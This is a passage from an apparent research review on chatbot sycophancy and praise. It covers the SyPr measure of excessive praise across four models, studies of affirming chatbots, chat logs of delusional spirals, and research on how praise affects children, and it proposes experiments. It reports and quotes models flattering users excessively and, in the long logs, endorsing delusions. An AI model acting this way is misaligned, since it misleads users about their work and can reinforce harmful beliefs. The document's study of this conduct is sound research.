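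By the end, people who had used the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people as before. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer an explanation based on feeling understood, which has little to do with false beliefs. People in the affirming group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and the smaller this gap was, the less satisfied they were with human company. They were no more certain of their views than people who had used the neutral chatbot. If this harm is real, it comes from a pleasant experience, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only distorted judgment matters. The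 researchers had listed the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

Praise may have contributed too. All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but in a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the affirming chatbot much higher than the neutral one for "esteem support", which includes recognising a person's strengths (d = 0.73). This suggests that affirming someone's reasoning can feel like a compliment.

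### How much people like being flattered

The claim that compliments mostly please people is only partly right. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 55% wanted to continue with the affirming one, often saying it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated supportive replies as better and more trustworthy, even though those replies made them less willing to apologise.

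But more flattery doesn't always please people more. Users in Naveed and Fain's study rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, though they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, and those who noticed fawning, which includes "excessive flattery", thought worse of the chatbot. However, people may be quicker to notice flattery when it is aimed at someone else.

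These ratings suggest that developers could train chatbots to be less fawning without annoying users, but they don't show that the praise users enjoy is harmless.

### The reply from research on praise

People who worry about praise can point out that none of the six studies in the table tested their claim. To do so, a study would have to vary praise separately from agreement, and then either let people fail at something or let them choose between a harder and an easier task.

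| Study | Closest it came to isolating praise | What people did after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Affirmed opinions with or without facts | Rated their opinions and themselves |
| Batista and Griffiths | Tried to make people feel intelligent and correct | Gave a final guess and a confidence rating |
| Cheng and colleagues | Varied how warm the reply was | Answered questions about the conflict |
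| Conlon and Schwardmann | Rated the flattery in each conversation | Made a decision |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Kept the tone the same while varying affirmation | Answered surveys for up to three weeks |
| Naveed and Fain | Varied how supportive the chatbot was | Rated their opinions again or revised an email |

The most serious gap is that most of the chatbot studies ended before participants had failed at anything. This matters because the children in Mueller and Dweck's study differed in enjoyment only after they had done badly. Some people in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study must have had a setback, but the researchers did not compare how people responded to one.

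Users' accounts give a hint of what might happen later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, describes people who lost motivation and began to doubt their work after discovering that their confidence rested on flattery. But people who post about a bad experience are not typical users, and they may have been reacting to learning that the chatbot had misled them rather than to the kind of praise it gave.

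The studies also did not test challenge seeking, which could have revealed harm before any failure. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks came close by asking people how many counting exercises they wanted to do for 25 cents each, but that measures willingness to do more work, not harder work. Researchers could easily adapt the guessing game to test this. They could have the chatbot call some players brilliant but not others, show everyone random examples that contradict their guesses, and then offer a choice between a harder puzzle and an easier one.

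This reply shows only that chatbot praise remains untested. In the newer experiments on children, the harm from person praise was small or absent, so a better chatbot study might well find no harm. Agreement, by contrast, has changed people's opinions, confidence and willingness to apologise in controlled experiments, though the size of the effect depends heavily on what the researchers compared agreement with.

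The two kinds of harm could also build on each other. The café owner might sign the lease because the chatbot agreed with her about failure rates. If the café then closes, the earlier compliment could affect whether she blames the location or decides she was never a natural entrepreneur. An experiment would need to study both agreement and praise to capture both steps.

Researchers could test both in one experiment. They would give people either balanced or one-sided evidence, separately assign them to receive person praise or none, and then give everyone the same setback. Every participant would count towards both comparisons, so about 780 people would be enough to look for an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations in each. Testing whether praise does more harm after one-sided evidence than after balanced evidence would take many more people.

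## What kinds of praise current models give

Experiments on chatbot praise should test the kinds of compliments chatbots often give, so researchers need to know whether models mostly praise people or their work, and how often the praise goes too far. In June 2026, Vennemeyer and colleagues published SyPr, a measure of this, and applied it to four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

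SyPr compares the praise in a reply with the praise the user has earned, which depends on how good the work is and how good one would expect it to be. Vennemeyer and colleagues based these two factors on Jennifer Henderlong and Mark Lepper's 2002 review of research on praise.

### How SyPr measures excess praise

A language model first goes through the reply sentence by sentence. It labels each sentence as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and gives each praising sentence a strength, m, between 0 and 1. "That's correct" scores near the bottom and "That's an exceptionally insightful observation" near the top. For each target, the observed praise P is the sum of the strengths:

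P = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Several mild compliments can therefore count for as much as one lavish one.

The next step is to work out how much praise the user has earned. The quality of the contribution, V, runs from 0 to 1. A correct answer to a factual question gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, while a piece of moral reasoning gets its mark under an existing grading scheme. The expected ability, E, is the score one would expect from that user, also between 0 and 1. The warranted praise W depends on the gap between them:

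W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scale α sets the most praise that any contribution can warrant. The intercept β₀ determines how much praise is due for work that just meets expectations, and the slope β₁ determines how quickly that amount rises as the work exceeds expectations.

The excess X is whatever praise remains after subtracting W, and the final score is a weighted sum over the three targets:

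X = max(0, P − W)

SyPr = λ(person) × X(person) + λ(process) × X(process) + λ(outcome) × X(outcome)

A reply with too little praise has an excess of zero, so the measure never penalises a model for being cold.

In an invented example, the scale is 1, the intercept is −1 and the slope is 3. An experienced writer, expected to score 0.6, shares a weak story that scores 0.3. The warranted praise is σ(−1 + 3 × (−0.3)) = σ(−1.9), or about 0.13. If the chatbot praises the story with a strength of 0.8, the excess is 0.67. A beginner, expected to score 0.3, shares a story that scores 0.9. The warranted praise is σ(−1 + 3 × 0.6) = σ(0.8), or about 0.69, so the same compliment has an excess of only 0.11.

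To set the real values, two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive, and fitted the formula to some of those labels. This gave the same result for all three targets: W = 3.22 × σ(−1.34 + 4.23 × (V − E)). By this formula, a correct answer to a school maths problem warrants about 3.0 units of praise if it comes from a five-year-old and 0.7 if it comes from a maths professor. The fitted weights λ ranged from 0.15 to 0.33. They reflect which praise looked excessive to the researchers and don't measure which praise does harm.

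Allowing for low expectations may not always be kind. In the study of teachers' praise, most children thought that a pupil who received inflated praise was less smart. An adult warmly praised for a simple answer might likewise conclude that the chatbot expected little of them, yet SyPr would count that praise as warranted.

### How often the four models over-praised

The test used 13,200 messages from simulated users. Some users stated who they were ("I am a math professor"), and others showed their expertise over a few turns of conversation. The users answered questions in maths, chemistry or economics, gave a moral argument, or offered an empty but deep-sounding statement that they thought was profound. Half of the messages ended with "What do you think?"

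| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, without the question | Excessive, with "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The first column overstates how effusive the models are because it counts plain confirmations such as "Yes, that's correct." The figures for GPT-5.4 are also inconsistent: each condition had half the messages, so 7.1% and 15.2% should give about 11% overall, and at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. It is therefore unclear whether Claude or GPT-5.4 over-praised less. When the researchers labelled replies by hand, they found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's, a difference well within the margin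 of error.

The kind of task mattered more than the model. Claude over-praised in 41.9% of replies to moral arguments, compared with 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. The hand labels show a similar gap between subjects, but they also put Claude at 17.0% on school maths, which is not negligible for a subject with right answers.

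A model can exaggerate more easily when it praises a moral argument, because there is no answer key to check the praise against. In one case, a user playing a therapist gave a shallow reason for becoming a doctor, that "being there seems better than walking away". Claude called this "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally".

Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution from the same user increased excessive praise in all four models. Claude praised slightly less often when asked, but more of its praise was excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models may treat a request for an opinion as a request for reassurance. If so, users who want honest feedback will often get less of it when they ask in the most natural way.

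Real conversations show a similar difference between topics. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude gave praise in proportion to merit and was willing to push back. Willison (2026) quotes the study as finding sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models, which SyPr did not cover, and found the most severe sycophancy when users wanted validation of themselves. Both studies combined praise with other behaviour, so they can't show how much of the problem was praise.

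Newer models may be less sycophantic. Anthropic changed its training data for Claude Opus 4.7 and found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as in Opus 4.6, and improvements in other areas.

### What the models praised

All four models mostly gave outcome praise, such as "that's a strong argument". Person praise and process praise were much less common, both overall and within the excessive praise.

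Vennemeyer and colleagues also sorted replies by what they praised. Praise for insight, which covers originality, nuance and depth, was the main kind in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, depending on the model. Praise for achievement, such as getting an answer right, came next at 13.0% to 22.9%, followed by praise for ability at 8.1% to 15.0%. Praise for learning or progress never exceeded 2.1%.

Praise for insight was the most often excessive and made up the largest share of excessive praise, while praise for achievement was usually fair. This ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the paper reports excessive praise for insight in at least 17.2% of every model's replies but lower overall rates of excessive praise for Claude and GPT-5.4.

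The models also didn't adjust their praise much to fit the work. The researchers sorted the messages into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest (summed across the three targets), while the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The other models showed the same pattern.

This comparison exaggerates the problem at the top of the range. The researchers labelled praise only as excessive or not, so their labels don't measure how much more praise excellent work deserved than the models gave it. The results are more informative at the bottom of the range, where contributions that warranted almost no praise still received 0.43 units from GPT-5.4 and 1.29 from DeepSeek.

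On factual questions, praise depended somewhat on the user's expected ability. Claude praised 67.7% of the least able users and about 51% of the most able, but GPT-5.4 praised between 55% and 60% at every level of ability. On moral arguments and supposedly profound statements, all the models praised experts about as often as beginners.

### How well the measure matches human judgment

When a reply that people found excessive was compared with one they found acceptable, the SyPr score was higher for the excessive reply 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 70% for GPT-5.4 when it was simply asked to rate sycophantic praise with the whole conversation in view. Counting the observed praise alone gave 85%, so most of the SyPr score's accuracy comes from measuring how much praise a reply contains, and accounting for how much the user deserved adds a useful amount.

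The replies in those comparisons had not been used to fit the formula, but the researchers who designed the measure had labelled them. The labels from the two schoolteachers who labelled replies independently are a harder test. SyPr picked out the replies the teachers found excessive 84% of the time, compared with 76% for observed praise alone and 70% for GPT-5.4's rating.

The teachers often disagreed about what counts as too much praise. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the researchers. The researchers scored 0.74 with each other. No formula can closely match human judgment when people differ this much.

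The estimates of users' expected ability are another weak point, especially for the tasks with the most excessive praise. To check these estimates, Vennemeyer and colleagues gave some simulated users a track record, such as getting a quarter of earlier questions right, and compared how models praised them. They could do this only for factual tasks. For profound statements, GPT-5.4 estimated a five-year-old's ability at 0.55, while the researchers had put it at 0.10. The high rates of excessive praise on these tasks are probably still real, because a quarter or more of the replies were also labeled excessive by hand, without using the estimates.

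Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no neutral point at which praise becomes excessive. A tutor for children may reasonably give more encouragement than an adviser to professionals, and cultures differ in how freely people praise. Developers can adjust the formula's values to suit these differences, including when they use the score as a training penalty. The study used short conversations and did not measure how praise affects users.

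### Praise in very long conversations

A few people who talk to a chatbot for months come to believe extraordinary things about themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users. In a delusional spiral, a false belief grows over a long exchange, often with the chatbot's encouragement. One user believed he had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared him to Einstein.

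We can't estimate from this sample how common this is. Some participants answered a survey seeking volunteers whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support community for people with such experiences. Journalists had already reported on several of the cases. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, were not in English, or were hard to process. Of the messages whose model could be identified from the logs, 81% involved GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

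On average, 37.5% of the chatbot messages a user received attributed grand significance to the user or to ideas in the chat. This category was limited to claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, so it excluded ordinary compliments. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". A broader category that included praise, encouragement and emotional reassurance covered 65% of messages. In another 3.6%, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or would admire them.

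The figure of 37.5% is less reliable than it looks. There were too many messages for people to read, so Gemini 3 Flash labelled them and the researchers checked 20 per category. Gemini had labelled 13 of the 20 as ascribing grand significance, but most human annotators agreed on only four of those. The annotators also barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.17). If only four in 13 of Gemini's labels were right across all the logs, the true figure would be nearer 12%, though 13 messages are far too few for a reliable correction. Even at 12%, a conversation with 500 chatbot replies would contain about 60 such claims.

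Conversations tended to continue for longer after a message of this kind. This may be because grand claims keep people talking, or because people who are already absorbed in a conversation draw out more such claims. The logs aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

*DelusionEval* (2026) found that recent chatbots still show behaviour typical of delusional spirals. It tested them on 589 conversation histories made from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced such spirals. Because these conversations had already gone wrong, the test is better evidence of whether a model will continue a spiral than of whether it would start one.

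*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Grandiose praise was one of several patterns in that group, so severe cases of it must be even rarer. But users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential, and such conversations became more common over the period studied.

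### The flattery people notice

People do not enjoy every kind of sycophancy. In two studies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a total of 586 people each read a conversation between someone else and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. Three of the scale's items measure obsequiousness, covering whether the chatbot flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces. Two others measure excitement, covering whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage.

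The table shows how each component correlated with readers' opinions of the chatbot, with the two studies in order.

| Opinion of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Wanting to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Quality of its information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |

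Readers who saw more fawning trusted the chatbot less, while those who saw more excitement trusted it more. These are correlations, and readers who disliked a chatbot for some other reason may have been quicker to call it a flatterer. Still, people who are praised by chatbots themselves make similar complaints. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that many Reddit users found the compliments at the start of ChatGPT's replies irritating rather than harmful, and one wanted it to "just answer the damn question directly". Others, often isolated or in distress, wanted the affirmation.

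These preferences may help explain why models praise people's work more than the people themselves. "What a fascinating argument" can sound like excitement about the subject, whereas "you are brilliant" is hard to take as anything but flattery. If raters reward the first and mark down the second, preference training would push models towards enthusiastic outcome praise. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, people are least likely to notice excess in the kind of praise they enjoy most.

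### Which worries about children fit

In short conversations, the usual compliment resembles the outcome praise in Kamins and Dweck's role-plays, not the praise for intelligence that worried Mueller and Dweck. After outcome praise, children in the role-plays judged themselves and their mistakes much as children did after process praise. The models also give little process praise, so users miss out on the kind with the best evidence of benefit.

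Models still give some person praise. Praise for ability was the main kind in roughly one reply in ten, and some outcome praise hints at a rare talent. Someone told that most people would never have thought of her answer may well conclude that she is gifted. If person praise does harm even when deserved, a measure of excessive praise will also miss some of that harm.

The worry about inflated praise fits short conversations better, because models often call ordinary ideas insightful or profound. But the research on children found the clearest signs of harm in those with low self-esteem, and SyPr varied only the users' expected ability. The findings on children suggest that inflated praise could harm an anxious professor more than a confident beginner. Researchers could test whether models inflate their praise for insecure users by repeating the test with the same work and expertise, but having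 some users say they expect the work to be terrible.

Praise in the longest conversations can be more extreme than either kind. A chatbot that tells someone he is destined to change history treats him as more special than other people, much as overvaluing parents treat their children. Parental overvaluation predicted narcissism rather than healthy self-esteem, but it did so over years of childhood, so the comparison with adults and chatbots is loose.

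Besides praising users, the chatbot in Moore and colleagues' logs endorsed delusional ideas in an average of 29.4% of its messages. The man it compared to Einstein also believed he had supernatural powers, and the chatbot agreed. That agreement may have done more than the compliment to keep him convinced.

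## Whether findings on children praised by adults apply to people praised by machines

In most of the experiments on children, an unfamiliar adult praised the child in a sentence or two, and the child got bad news within the hour. A chatbot user is usually an adult, may be praised every day, and gets the bad news from somebody else, perhaps months later. Each of these differences could increase or reduce the harm that praise does.

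In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), Henderlong and Lepper reviewed three decades of research and concluded that praise can raise, lower or have no effect on intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Provided the child thinks it is sincere, praise helps when it credits her success to something she can control, lets her feel she is acting by choice, sets standards she can reach, and makes her feel competent without relying much on comparisons with other people.

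Some of these conditions were partly guesswork, because Henderlong and Lepper found hardly any experiments on sincerity and few on standards. Their list can show where a chatbot differs from a teacher, but not how much the difference matters.

### Sincerity when the speaker has no motive

People respond to a computer's compliments even when they know the compliments are empty, although Henderlong and Lepper expected people to dismiss praise that is gushing or very general. If chatbot users did dismiss such praise, flattery would do them little good or harm.

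Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer, which gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with how well they had done. Compared with people who got generic feedback, they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise.

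The experiment was small, with about 14 people in each group, and the computer's flattery in 1997 was much cruder than a chatbot's. The most worrying result is that participants who were flattered rated their own performance higher. Person praise is supposed to do harm by changing what people believe about themselves, and here empty praise seems to have affected people's judgment of their own work as well as their mood.

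People may also be less suspicious of a machine. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) ran five studies on how shoppers respond to compliments from service robots and human staff. Shoppers were more receptive to flattery from robots but preferred praise from humans. They thought a person who flattered them was acting selfishly and a person who praised them meant well, whereas a robot seemed to have no motive.

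Giving the robot a human appearance didn't change this. Drawing attention to its thought processes made shoppers see more motive behind its words and prefer praise over flattery more strongly. Some chatbots now display a summary of their reasoning before they answer, which might also make users warier of flattery, though findings from a shop may not apply to a conversation about someone's novel.

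Vennemeyer and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that praise from machines works even when people recognise it as insincere. Fogg and Nass tested that directly, but the finding by Chai and colleagues is about motives. A listener can think a compliment has no motive behind it and still believe it.

Users could become suspicious of the company instead of the chatbot. Mishra (2024) argues in *AI's Honey Trap* that companies design chatbots to be agreeable because people like being agreed with. Someone who shares that view may distrust a chatbot's compliments as they would a salesman's.

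### What a compliment implies about ability

Praise for an easy task can suggest that the speaker didn't expect the listener to manage it. Henderlong and Lepper describe a 1986 experiment by Meyer, Mittag and Engler in which two adults first took a test to give two "teachers" an idea of their ability. Both adults then solved a task, and the teachers told both that they were right but praised only one. The praised adult typically concluded that they had done badly on the test, and felt worse. The other concluded that they had done well.

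Young children tend to think that a pupil who is praised is more able than one who isn't. In a 1979 study by Meyer and colleagues, high school students and adults read about two pupils and judged the unpraised one to be more able, while fifth graders in remedial classes chose the praised one. Until about third grade, children don't clearly separate effort from ability. Older children think that someone who has to try harder must be less able, so they can take praise for an easy success as a sign that they are thought to have low ability.

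Henderlong and Lepper doubt that this happens often in ordinary classrooms, because a teacher rarely praises only one of two pupils who have done equally well. In a private conversation with a chatbot, only one person receives feedback, so the user has no such comparison to make.

In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated the 1986 experiment with computers instead of human evaluators. Mishra later reported that people responded well to the computer's praise even for trivial successes, and took it at face value instead of asking what it implied about them. An adult may therefore feel pleased when a chatbot congratulates them on an easy answer, even though the same words from a teacher would have felt patronising.

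That may change as chatbots retain more information about their users. The 1986 inference depends on an evaluator who already has a view of the listener's ability, and Mishra's computers used very basic text interfaces. eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, notes that AI assistants and AI companions now offer memory and personalisation. If a chatbot has read a student's essays all year and then praises her for spelling "necessary", she has more reason to wonder how it rates her ability.

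The usual advice to praise effort may also fail with teenagers. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues cite work by Amemiya and Wang (2018) suggesting that process praise can backfire with adolescents because they tend to take it as a sign that adults think they have little ability. A teenager would probably take a chatbot's praise that way only if she thought the chatbot had an opinion of her. Some might, since eSafety also reports that teenagers may treat even a general-purpose assistant as a social partner.

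Chatbots have a further problem with praising effort. Henderlong and Lepper point out that children may discount praise for hard work when the speaker can't know how hard they worked. A teacher has watched the child work, but a chatbot sees only the essay the child pasted in, so it is guessing if it says "You must have worked hard on this." Process praise that refers to something in the text, such as "Answering the objection before making your own case was a good choice," should be easier to believe.

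Culture affects these inferences too. When Salili and Hau ran a version of Meyer's experiment in China, students who were praised for a maths test rated both their effort and their ability very highly. They thought effort and ability went together, so praise for effort didn't imply that they lacked talent. The same chatbot reply could therefore encourage a student in China but slightly insult one in the United States by implying low ability.

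Age also seems to affect how much praise motivates people in general. Henderlong and Lepper report that a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that verbal rewards, such as praise, increased how interested both children and college students said they were in a task, but made only the college students more likely to return to it when they were free to do something else. On this evidence, adults gain more from praise than children do, so the experiments on children may understate its benefits for chatbot users. But much of this research measured motivation only after success, so the benefits may not last through a failure.

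### Choice, and praise that arrives every day

Rewards can make an activity less attractive. In an experiment Henderlong and Lepper describe, preschoolers who drew with felt-tip pens to earn a promised reward were later less interested in drawing than children who got the same reward as a surprise. The usual explanation is that the first group came to think they were drawing for the reward. Praise mostly doesn't have this effect because people don't expect it.

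People can learn to expect praise, though. Birch, Marlin and Rotter (1984) gave preschoolers kefir, a yogurt-like drink, over four weeks. Some children heard "You're a really good taster" for drinking it, and others earned snacks or cinema tickets. Both groups ended up liking kefir less than they had at first. A third group received just as many rewards without having to drink anything for them, and came to like it more. Henderlong and Lepper think praise had the same effect as the rewards partly because, after so many repetitions, the children expected it.

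Praise from a chatbot may resemble those four weeks more than one sentence from a stranger. In a test by Vennemeyer and colleagues, about 15% of GPT-5.4's replies contained excessive praise. At that rate, a user who shares ideas with a chatbot and gets ten replies a day would receive nearly 550 excessive compliments a year. The true number for most people is probably much lower, because every message in that test offered an answer or idea the model could praise, and many ordinary requests don't.

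Vennemeyer and colleagues left autonomy out of their measure because users generally don't see strategic motives behind an AI's praise. That addresses the worry that praise will feel manipulative, but the preschoolers didn't need to suspect manipulation to lose their liking for kefir. A user who writes a poem every evening and is always told it is lovely could likewise come to write for the reply, and stop when the replies stop.

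In a 1974 classroom study by Rowe, pupils who were praised more also gave up sooner, checked the teacher's face more often and answered in a questioning tone. Teachers may have praised these pupils more because they were already hesitant. The equivalent for a chatbot user would be sending the chatbot each paragraph for approval before writing the next.

Constant praise could also lose its effect. Henderlong and Lepper suggest that praise may motivate children in China and Japan partly because adults there seldom give it. If users stop noticing a chatbot's compliments, the compliments will do little good or harm. But some of the writers they cite fear that people who get used to praise will take its absence as a sign of failure, so a user might read a neutral reply as criticism. The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* didn't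 vary praise, so we can't tell from it which of these happens.

In one respect, a chatbot threatens autonomy less than a teacher does. Praise that pressures the listener, such as "You did very well on that one, just as you should," has motivated people less than praise that simply informs them, and in some experiments it left children less interested than no feedback at all. Teachers and parents have authority over a child, but a chatbot doesn't grade most of its users and has little reason to pressure them this way.

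### Standards and comparisons

Henderlong and Lepper worried that lavish praise makes people anxious about doing as well next time, an idea behind the later drawing experiment. They expected these standards to matter most when people will meet the same task or speaker again. The children in the drawing experiment, which took place in a museum, believed that a painter was looking at their work. A chatbot user can start a new conversation with no record of the earlier praise, so she has less reason to fear disappointing anyone.

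A chatbot with memory takes away some of that freedom. And who is watching makes no difference if the user has adopted the standard as her own.

Praise can also set a useful standard by telling people what they did right. In a 1970s experiment by Scheer, children who heard "Great! I like the way you are sorting by shape" performed better than children who heard only "Great!" or no praise. A chatbot can give such specific praise more easily than a teacher with thirty pupils, because it can refer to particular lines of every draft.

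Praise that compares someone with other people carries a different risk. Henderlong and Lepper note that a teacher can't tell every pupil they are above average, because the class would notice, but an experimenter who sees children one at a time can. A chatbot also talks to its users separately. When Claude told a user that most people would not naturally arrive at an answer like his, it could have told thousands of others the same.

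Praise for doing better than others tends to increase motivation at the time. Henderlong and Lepper suspected that it would leave people less able to cope once others did better than them, but no experiment had properly tested this when they wrote. Chatbot users will usually find out how they compare elsewhere, such as in a job application or a competition.

### Setbacks that come later and from somewhere else

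When children in the experiments fail at a puzzle, the praise is almost the only opinion they have heard of their puzzle-solving. A novelist who is rejected by publishers after two months will have heard many opinions from friends, a writing group and the chatbot, so any one compliment should matter less. However, having a novel rejected also hurts more than failing to finish a puzzle.

The effect of praise doesn't always weaken with time. In Henderlong's experiments, it sometimes appeared only weeks later, though among preschoolers the delayed effect was beneficial, even after person praise.

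A user can also blame the chatbot. After publishers reject her book, a novelist can readily decide that the chatbot that praised her talent knows nothing about publishing. She would then lose confidence in its praise instead of in her talent, and person praise would do less harm than the experiments on children suggest. In those experiments, the adult who called a child smart also told her that she had failed, so she couldn't easily decide that the adult knew nothing about puzzles. The novelist is less likely to blame the chatbot if she shows it the rejection letter and it tells her that the publishers were wrong.

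### Children who use chatbots

The research on praise should apply most directly to children who talk to chatbots, because only the speaker is different. The effect depends partly on how seriously children take what a chatbot tells them. Psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by age seven, children often prefer technology to people, including teachers, as a source of facts.

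SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University had 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds choose whether to put each of 21 questions to ChatGPT or to a parent. ChatGPT was available in voice mode on a tablet, and the parent waited by a phone in another room. The table shows the average scores, which could range from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT).

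| Subject of the seven questions | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as the distance to the moon | +2.23 | +2.09 |
| Other people, such as why someone keeps looking at you | +2.74 | +2.83 |
| The child's own life, such as her first word | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of +2.8 means choosing ChatGPT for about five of the seven questions. The children had just chatted with it for around five minutes, and the researchers had told it the children's names and interests, so some of its appeal may have been novelty. All the families came from one Swedish university city.

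The study didn't test praise, but it suggests that children's trust in a chatbot's compliment may depend on what kind of statement they take it to be. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." If children see "you're very clever" as a statement about themselves, they may trust their mother's opinion over the chatbot's. But they also preferred ChatGPT for questions about what other people's behaviour meant, which suggests that they may see judgments about people as facts to look up. In that case, a chatbot's verdict on how clever they are could influence them a lot.

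Most of the children (82%) said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, including 94% of the eight-year-olds. One six-year-old said, "Yes, he just lied." That child evidently thought the machine could have intentions, unlike the shoppers in the study by Chai and colleagues, who saw no motive behind a robot's words. A child who thinks of a chatbot as a person may react to its praise much as she would to a person's.

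Psychologists disagree about how well young children see through empty praise. Henderlong and Lepper cite evidence that children tend to take insincere remarks literally until about third grade. They also quote William Damon, who argued that children are perfectly able to ask why people feel the need to flatter them. If the first view is right, the youngest users are the most likely to believe a chatbot's praise and the least likely to conclude from it that the chatbot thinks they lack ability. Person praise also encouraged preschoolers but seemed to discourage older girls, so the risk may be greater for older children than for the youngest.

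### An experiment that could settle the question

A good test would run for weeks, with praise for real work and failures that nobody had rigged. It could start with adults. Researchers would measure everyone's self-esteem a week before the first session, so that the praise couldn't affect the answers. Participants would practise reasoning problems with a chatbot in ten short sessions over two weeks. The chatbot would give everyone the same explanations and corrections, and after each correct answer it would say "That's correct." The researchers would randomly assign people to five groups, which would differ only in the sentence the chatbot said next.

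| Group | What the chatbot adds |
|---|---|
| Person praise | "You're really good at this." |
| Process praise | "Checking each case first was a good way to do it." |
| Outcome praise | "That's a good solution." |
| Inflated outcome praise | "That's an incredibly good solution." |
| No praise | Nothing |

The experiment has to fix the wording of the praise, since a chatbot would otherwise vary it and might start agreeing with people's mistakes. The sentence praising process would need a few versions so that it always described what the person had done. The no-praise group would still get a friendly and attentive chatbot. Henderlong and Lepper criticise an early study in which the experimenter deliberately ignored the children in the comparison group, which made praise look better than it was.

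After the two weeks, everyone would take a reasoning test on another organisation's website and get an honest score. The test would be hard enough that nearly all of them would miss a pass mark announced in advance. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues also used a real failure, a tangram puzzle of a camel, but they excluded the ten children who solved it from the analysis. Excluding them can bias the result, because praise may affect who succeeds, so the new study should analyse everyone, including those who pass.

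A week later, participants would choose ten more problems, each from either a hard set that teaches more or an easy set they would probably get right. The main result would be how many hard problems they chose. They would also make a similar choice just before the test, because inflated praise might put people off challenges before they have failed at anything. The researchers would ask participants how they explained their score, whether they believed the chatbot, and how well they thought the chatbot expected them to do.

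The study would need about 560 people in each group, or 2,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between each kind of praise and no praise, after correcting for the four comparisons. That would also be enough to detect an effect that changed by 0.2 standard deviations for every standard deviation of self-esteem. But if inflated praise harms only the tenth of people with the lowest self-esteem, each group would include about 56 of them, so the researchers should recruit extra people with low self-esteem.

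This would show what praise from a chatbot does, but not whether the same words from a human would have a different effect. To test this, human tutors could send the same scripted sentences to another set of participants. Even if this part of the study compared only person praise with no praise, it would need about 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects of a tutor's praise and a chatbot's.

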